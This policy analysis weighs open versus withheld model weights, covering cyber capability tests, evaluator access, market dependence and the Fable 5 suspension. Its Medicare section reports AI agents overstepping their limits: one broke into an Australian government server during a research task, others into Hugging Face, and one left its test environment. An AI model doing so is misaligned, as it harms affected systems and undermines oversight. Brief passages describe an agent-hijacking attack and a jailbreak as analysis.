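These results show that GLM-5.3 is capable and rarely refuses. Whether it also significantly increases what malicious actors can do, as Anthropic claims, depends on what they could already do without it. Kimi K3 was already available, and CAISI found it better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, so criminals already had access to part of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find, without using such models. But what researchers can do is a poor guide to what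 less skilled criminals can do, and finding a bug is only the first step towards exploiting it.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Biological misuse is harder to test because someone has to do the physical work. A model can answer a written question about growing cells, but a novice following its answer may still contaminate the culture.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which novices worked in a biology laboratory with or without help from AI models. They found no significant difference between the two groups on the main outcome. The trial is better evidence about novices than a written test, and it suggests that high scores on written tests can exaggerate how much AI models help them.

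The trial's confidence interval was wide, so the result does not rule out that AI helps. In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices work with AI and 100 without, and five in each group complete a difficult procedure. The best estimate is that AI made no difference, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.3 times the success rate without AI. The result would be consistent with AI tripling the success rate or cutting it by two-thirds.

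The participants used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. The trial compared having AI with not having it, so it did not measure what releasing weights adds. To measure that, researchers would have to compare novices using an open model without safeguards to novices using a hosted model that still refuses harmful requests.

Misuse by state weapons programmes may also be a concern. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic, after testing Claude Opus 4.6, could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such programmes may already have the laboratory skills that novices lack, so a trial with novices provides little evidence of how much a model would help them.

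### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model's weights usually only delays the arrival of its abilities in open models, because other developers catch up. Several organisations have estimated this delay by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates.

The most detailed estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on several longer simulated attacks. These included a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the network attack, it got about as far as a model almost seven months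 older.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports similar results for that model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports GLM-5.3's result on an index in which the research institute Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity tests.

| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
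|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | 6–7 months |

For general ability, Zhang cites an older Epoch AI estimate of a lag of six months to a year. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on the Chrome test about four months after Anthropic announced that model, but on Epoch's index it is level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. A model can catch up on one kind of task, especially one its developer trained it for, and still be further behind on others.

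How much a delay of a few months helps depends on what defenders do in that time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals with a new ability cause 10 units of harm a month when no targets are protected, and that defenders protect another tenth of all targets each month. If criminals get the ability immediately, the total harm is 10 + 9 + 8 + ... + 1, or 55 units. If they get it five months later, half of the targets are already protected and the total is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, or 15 units. But if defenders start work only when the open model appears, the total is still 55 units, starting five months later.

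This calculation assumes that criminals can't use the withheld model in the meantime, which is a safer assumption under restricted access than under ordinary hosted access.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, may shorten the delay. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign developers of distilling American models without permission, and said the copies appear comparable on some tests but do not match the originals. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always is, citing GLM-5.1's hacking abilities. The White House's claim, if correct, means that withholding weights gains more time than the test scores suggest. But if Lebovic is right, selling hosted access can help competitors build open models that are just as dangerous.

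Restricting access to a model makes it harder to distill because fewer people can collect its answers. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on the Chrome test even though few people could use Mythos Preview, so distilling Mythos Preview probably doesn't explain the result. Z.ai may have learned from other models or trained its own model well.

Theft could end the delay immediately, at least for the thief. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so ordinary criminals might still have to wait for an open model.

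Competition also limits what one country can achieve by withholding weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if American developers abandoned open models, Chinese ones would spread anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards. He wants the United States to pay for safer open models instead. This is a good reason not to expect much from a purely American restriction, but it applies less to a model well ahead of every open model.

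### What capability tests leave out

A model that breaks into a simulated network might fail against a real one, because AISI's simulated networks have no staff looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws can make that many attempts in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a bank's live system would probably attract attention.

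Tests can also exaggerate a model's skill when it has seen the material before. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in publicly available code. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, which can make a planted change easier to spot. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even after the researchers told it not to. In Anthropic's study, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws, which memory can't explain, but experts were working with it, so that result is weak evidence of what an unskilled criminal could do.

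Other weaknesses make tests underestimate the danger. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, while criminals can spend as long as they like improving a model they have downloaded. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, said existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Zhang complains that developers often leave unclear which attacker they have in mind. He suggests that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and available time before testing. A single score can't describe the risk from both the attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined, who has a million dollars for computing, and a teenager who downloads a model that someone else has already altered.

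Even a perfect test of ability would leave out most of what determines the harm from an attack method, which depends on how many people try it, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 1% succeed, for 10 successful attacks. An open model that doubles the success rate raises this to 20. If it also makes attacks so cheap that criminals make 5,000 attempts, the total rises to 100. If defenders use the same model to repair their systems and halve the success rate, the total falls to 50.

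The number of attempted attacks matters more as attacks get cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Laboratory tests can measure prices and success rates, but not how many people will decide to attack.

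## Outside scrutiny with and without the weights

Five outside organisations, one of them a competitor, tested GLM-5.3 or its predecessor in 2026. Z.ai could not choose their tests or hold back their results. A developer that withholds its weights has more control, because outsiders can study the model only through its servers or by agreement. The number of faults this leaves undiscovered depends on what access the developer gives, and to whom.

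### What researchers can do with each kind of access

A researcher with hosted access sends requests and reads the answers. Some providers also return the probabilities behind an answer or sell fine-tuning, but they decide how much of this to allow. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide extra layers, such as content filters, which distort a user's impression of the model. If a hosted model refuses a question about viruses, the researcher can't easily tell whether the refusal came from the model's training or from a filter. The provider can also block the researcher's account, which is a particular risk for people who test safeguards because their work looks like misuse.

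Outside safety researchers who have the weights avoid these problems. They can retrain the model and study its internal calculations. They can also use a version that doesn't refuse requests, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025).

But the weights are only one part of a product. In July 2025 the US government's CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two, and at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the whole attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user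 on other websites. A researcher with only the weights could not have found this attack, because it relied on flaws in the software around the model. (OpenAI chose to publicise this case, which ended well for it.)

| What the researcher wants to do | Open weights | Ordinary hosted access | Access arranged with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model or remove its refusals | Yes | Only as far as the provider's fine-tuning service allows | If the agreement allows it |
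| Trace its internal calculations | Yes | No | If the agreement allows it |
| Test the filters and software around it | No | Yes, from the outside | Yes, sometimes from the inside |
| Read the training data | Only if the developer publishes that too | No | If the agreement allows it |
| Read records of the developer's own use | No | No | If the agreement allows it |
| Repeat a test on the same model later | Yes | Only while the provider keeps that version | Only while the agreement lasts |

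Arranged access can allow the deepest scrutiny, but very few people get it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one team with the weights has a 5% chance of finding a flaw. If the teams' chances are independent, at least one of four teams would find it 19% of the time, and at least one of a hundred teams would find it more than 99% of the time. If a team inside the company, with training records and staff to question, has a 40% chance, at least one of four such teams would find the flaw 87% of the time.

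A few well-placed evaluators can therefore do almost as well as a crowd. They do much better when the only evidence of a problem is in the company's records, which the crowd cannot see. The calculation leaves out one advantage of the crowd, which is that the developer did not choose its members. But the crowd also includes criminals, who will not report what they find.

### Which models safety researchers use

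The research value of a release depends on whether researchers use the model. Two replies to Greenblatt's post gave impressions of this, without usage counts. One claimed that safety researchers had "barely used" the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and had worked instead with small ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ. The other said that people did use Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger models.

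Cost is one likely reason. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to run DeepSeek V3 cost at least $256,000, not including servers. The 8-billion-parameter version of R1 could run on a personal computer.

The observation no longer holds for safety testing in general. In 2026 Chen included DeepSeek V4 among the 67 models whose shared failures he measured, and Britain's AI Security Institute ran DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 through simulated cyberattacks. These tests are evidence that researchers study the largest open models, but they needed only the models' outputs, which a hosted copy would have supplied.

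Some of the work on correlated failure needed weights, or would have been difficult without them. Hossain and colleagues trained their own copies of a Qwen model, and Goel and colleagues' similarity measure uses answer probabilities that a hosted provider may not return. OpenAI also needed weights when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, but it was working on its own model before releasing it.

A count of safety papers by model would give a better answer if it separated studies that retrain a model or examine its internals from studies that only send it questions. If the first kind still relies mostly on small models, a developer could publish its small models and withhold its largest without hindering researchers much. The sceptical commenter drew roughly this conclusion, and added that developers can filter biology out of a small model's training data at little commercial cost because most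 customers prefer the large one.

The weakness of this compromise is that small models may lack the behaviour that most needs study. A model that can't break into a website can't help researchers learn when a stronger model would do so. The same commenter expected large open models to become more useful for safety research as the tools for working with them improved.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, eastern Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

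The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare site and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

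OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its security team had written up the Medicare case by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at its address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent.

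Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took the last 14. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

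Publishing the model's weights would not have revealed the break-in. Weights contain no readable list of the websites a model has visited, and the evidence was in OpenAI's logs and on the Australian server. If the weights had been public before June, outsiders who gave the model similar tools and tasks might have noticed that it attacked websites when it couldn't find an answer, and might have warned the agencies that run those sites. Release would also have given criminals a model that could break into a government website without human help.

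Widespread use of open models could make such incidents harder to find. OpenAI discovered this one because it had kept records of its agents' work and could search them all. If a thousand companies each ran an open model with the same tendency, no organisation would have all the records, and each company would have to discover its own break-ins.

The Medicare case is therefore a better argument for faster reporting than for publishing weights. If a rule had given developers three days to tell the victim, the victim would have known at least 26 days sooner. Quicker detection could have saved more time. OpenAI has apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He also said that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately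 and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Other incidents may have stayed private for longer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* stresses that no court has tested these allegations and that the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

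The complaint also describes an agent that left its test environment on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, far sooner than in the Medicare case, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Greenblatt wrote that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. A few outside groups already had some access. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and each company let METR work with its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies'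 redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Reviewers with this kind of access can still reach unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case about the risks of AI research and development, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use whose sample was too small and questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR then examined similar incidents at Anthropic.

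In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. These evaluators were meant to watch a model's development and question the staff responsible, instead of testing only the finished product.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. The choice drew attention because Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly.

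The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, comes much closer to the pledge. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports these terms and adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

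OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but described their access as "nothing like employee level".

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
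| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
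| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

By late November, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had delivered something much weaker than Altman promised. OpenAI's evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, can speak only to some staff, and are not checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it presented the agreements, describing them instead as part of its commitments under the September White House accord, in which six companies voluntarily agreed to outside assessment. It calls the agreements a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

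METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, including the records from monitoring it. That narrow scope could matter in a case like Medicare, because METR would have no particular reason to see an agent attack a website during a different run. An evaluator who could search the records of every run might have found the June break-in before OpenAI did, although there would be billions of runs to search.

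Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make remaining staff more cautious about what they tell evaluators, and Balesni says former colleagues are already afraid to speak.

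Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Even generous access does not solve this problem, which affects people who download weights as much as evaluators embedded at the company. Embedded evaluators can partly get around it by studying records of the model's real use, but only if the company shares them.

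Legal protection would help the much larger group of researchers who have only hosted access. A developer could offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test its safeguards in good faith and report what they find. This would require little of the developer and would spread scrutiny well beyond a few chosen organisations. Deciding who counts as acting in good faith would be hard, since a criminal could also claim to be a researcher. Researchers would still be unable to see the model's internal calculations or the company's records, so they could find more faults in the public product but would not learn of an incident like the one in Australia.

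## Dependence on a few providers: market data and losses of access

A provider can close a hospital's account as well as a researcher's, and a government can order it to do so. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer after an order from the US government. How much a customer loses depends on how many other suppliers it has and how quickly it can switch to one.

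### Who supplies companies with models

Two venture capital firms have surveyed companies about their spending on language models. One of them, Menlo Ventures, surveyed about 500 decision-makers at American companies for *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of the spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. To make the estimate, Menlo asked respondents how they divided their AI work among models, weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use, and compared the results with published accounts.

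a16z put OpenAI first instead, with about 56%. Its survey covered 100 chief information officers at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each firm found its own investment in the lead. The samples may explain some of this. Very large companies often signed up with OpenAI early, while Menlo also counted startups and found that Anthropic was especially strong in programming.

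The leader differs between the surveys, but both show a concentrated market. The market shares Menlo reports give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,800, roughly what three or four equal-sized providers would produce. In the a16z survey, OpenAI's 56% share alone adds more than 3,100 to the index.

Companies also seldom switch providers. In an earlier Menlo survey, 11% of teams had done so in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing provider, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. This could be because switching is hard or because most customers were satisfied.

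### A third of the use for 4% of the money

Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, reported in 2026 that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only 4% of the revenue. People who favour open models often quote this finding. Mozilla based it on a survey of developers and data from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*).

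The two halves of Mozilla's figure probably come from different studies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads or writes, by late 2025. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models earned more than 95% of the revenue on OpenRouter. According to MIT Sloan, the data for that second study ran from May to September 2025, when open models handled only about 20% of the tokens. The Open Source Initiative quotes Mozilla's report as giving 20% of use and 4% of revenue.

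We can use prices to check which pairing fits. If open models handle 20% of tokens for 4% of revenue, a token from a closed model costs on average (96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20), or 6 times as much as one from an open model. Nagle and Yue measured a price difference of about that size.

| Data | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of revenue | Price of a closed token relative to an open one |
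|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, mid-2025 | 20% | 4% | 6 times |
| Mozilla, 2026 | About 33% | 4% | 12 times |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 times or more |

The last row comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), which reports data from Vercel, another company that passes requests on to models. The Vercel data suggest that Mozilla's combination was roughly right for at least one service by mid-2026, even if Mozilla assembled it from older data.

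None of these figures covers the whole market. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of it, and Nagle says the service attracts people unusually willing to try open models. Its data also leave out models that people run on their own machines, which are all open, and chatbot subscriptions, which are mostly for closed models. OpenRouter and Vercel earn money when customers use many models, so they benefit from reports that customers do. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

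The shares have also changed quickly. On Vercel, open models went from 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 62% on 22 August. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models alone passed half of OpenRouter's use that summer. A third is therefore too low an estimate of open models' share on these two services today, though it may still be too high for large companies, which by Menlo's count did 87% of their AI work with closed models in mid-2025.

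Revenue may be a better measure of dependence than token volume. A company might use a cheap open model to sort a million emails and an expensive closed one to check its contracts. Sorting the emails would use most of the tokens, but losing the closed model would probably hurt the company more.

Customers who use several models are less vulnerable to losing access to one. On Vercel, teams that sent more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models, while teams that sent 100 to 1,000 used one. The heaviest users can therefore move work between models fairly easily. A small clinic with one supplier has less work to move but probably has nobody on staff who knows how to move it.

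Nagle and Yue also found customers paying for closed models when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on standard tests. These customers may have found it hard or expensive to switch, distrusted foreign developers, or valued something the tests didn't measure. Only the first of these is a form of dependence, and the data can't separate it from the other two.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

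Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which it gave only to selected cyber defenders, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world.

Lutnick's order was based on export control, which governments normally use for goods such as weapons and advanced chips. American rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner inside the United States gains access to controlled technology, so the order extended to Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He threatened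 criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, calls the measure the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the government did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. A company that could verify nationality might have kept serving its American customers, though they would have given up some privacy.

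In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it believed the government had acted because officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

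Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak's marginal risk was close to zero, and the suspension prevented very little misuse. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its evidence.

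A previous dispute between Anthropic and the US government makes the order harder to judge. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. This doesn't prove that the dispute influenced the order, but when a government gives no public reasons, customers can't tell a safety measure from a punishment or predict whether their own supplier will face a similar order.

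The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, more than 18 days after switching it off. In return for the withdrawal of the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Noqta, a small technology site, adds that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

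By the time customers regained access to the model, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic sent those requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

### How much the suspension cost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but few of them can have come to depend on it in three days. Customers whose software automatically adopts the latest model were most at risk. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their sales systems and programming tools for automatic updates of this kind, and to make sure any replacement met their rules on data and testing.

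Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the obvious replacement was Opus 4.8. Customers could switch to it without signing a new contract, and some might already have been using it. OpenAI and Google were also still selling their models. Most users therefore lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, which is much less than losing AI altogether. Neither Anthropic nor Greenberg Traurig estimated the monetary value of this loss.

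The selected defenders had a harder time replacing Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. For two weeks they could not use it to find flaws before attackers did.

The suspension is better evidence of how easily access can disappear than of how much harm follows. Suppose a company loses $100,000 for each day without a model and $10,000 for each day it uses a weaker one (both numbers are invented). An 18-day suspension costs it $1.8 million without a replacement and $180,000 with one. If keeping a tested replacement ready costs $50,000 a year, the company saves money on average when the yearly chance of such a suspension is above about 3% ($50,000 ÷ $1.62 million).

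The same order would have done far more damage if it had covered all of Anthropic's models and come a year after customers had built their work on them. By Menlo's estimate, it would have interrupted 40% of American companies' spending on language models. Competitors might not have had enough chips to serve all those customers at once.

### Commercial decisions and technical failures

Providers also cut customers off for business reasons. After SpaceX bought the company that makes Cursor, a popular programming tool, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. SpaceX develops its own AI models, so OpenAI would have been supplying a competitor. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final date, which gave Cursor almost 11 weeks to prepare.

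Cursor was well placed to cope because it had never relied on a single supplier. Tully and colleagues attribute part of its early success to this, since its users could try Claude Sonnet 3.5 as soon as Anthropic released it. Users who prefer OpenAI's models can also get them elsewhere, though they may have to learn a different tool.

Anthropic had acted more abruptly in June 2025 against Windsurf, another programming tool. Amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of its direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. That summer Anthropic also ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service. In all three cases the customer was, or was about to become, part of a competing AI developer. A hospital runs little risk of that, so these cases are better evidence of the risk to software companies than to ordinary users.

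Technical failures affect every customer but usually last only hours. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services went down for more than four hours after engineers installed a monitoring system that overloaded the software managing its servers. The Fable 5 suspension lasted about 100 times as long, but Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8, whereas the outage left OpenAI's customers without any OpenAI model.

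A second hosted model is the usual protection against an outage. Some services make the switch automatically. OpenRouter, for example, lets developers name one model as a fallback for another (Fradkin, *Demand for LLMs*, 2025). A fallback works poorly if both models depend on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for around three hours.

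Suppose two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each one's downtime comes from a supplier they share, the overlap rises to almost 9 hours. A customer that wants a real backup therefore has to find out who carries and hosts each model.

### What open weights would have prevented

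Open weights protect customers against some of these losses better than others.

| Cause | Example | Notice and length | Would another hosted model help? | Would an open model help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | OpenAI, December 2024 | None; over 4 hours | Yes, unless it shares the failed supplier | Yes, if the customer has its own copy or can change hosts |
| Provider's commercial decision | OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | Almost 11 weeks; no planned end | Yes, while other providers are willing to sell | Yes, but only with versions already published |
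| Government order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hours; over 18 days | Yes, if the order does not cover it | Yes, for copies that the government cannot reach |

Published weights protect users most against commercial decisions. If OpenAI had published the weights of the models that Cursor used, it could not have taken those models away. It could still have kept its next model from Cursor, and a programming tool that can't offer the newest models may lose its users. A hospital that only wants to keep summarising patient notes would be much better protected, because last year's model can still do the job.

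An open model helps in a technical failure mainly because several companies can host it. If one host goes down, the customer can send the same requests to another and get the same model, which is rarely so easy with a closed one. Running the model in-house replaces the outside host with the customer's own servers, and a small hospital's servers may well fail more often than OpenAI's.

Most users of open models will probably rent them from a host. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open models faster than they acquire their own hardware to run them. Mozilla found that only 51% of developers had put an open model into production, compared with 63% for closed models. A customer that rents an open model still depends on a host but can choose among several.

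Government orders are harder to escape. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, foreign users who downloaded them in the first three days could have kept their copies. But companies that host models in the United States would still have had to obey any order addressed to them. Foreign users would also have needed powerful chips, whose export the US government has restricted for years. A country that relies on open models because it fears the US government will cut off its access may therefore still be constrained by US chip controls, although chips it already owns are difficult to switch off from abroad.

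Publishing Fable 5's weights would also have been a dangerous way to avoid an 18-day interruption. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and many of Fable 5's extra safeguards run on Anthropic's servers, so anyone with the weights would have had something close to Mythos 5. Criminals would have had permanent access to capabilities that Anthropic had limited to selected defenders.

Customers needed an adequate model that nobody could withdraw, but it didn't have to be Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 was already available to anyone with the hardware or a willing host. Dependence is therefore a weaker reason to publish the most capable model, and a stronger reason to keep good open models available. The case for keeping them available is strongest for users who have no trustworthy hosted alternative, such as a government agency whose possible suppliers all answer to the same foreign government.

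The power to switch a model off is also a safety measure. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter in the late afternoon and disabled both models by the end of the day. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials apparently feared, disabling the models that quickly could have prevented serious attacks. Nobody could have disabled an open model in this way. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

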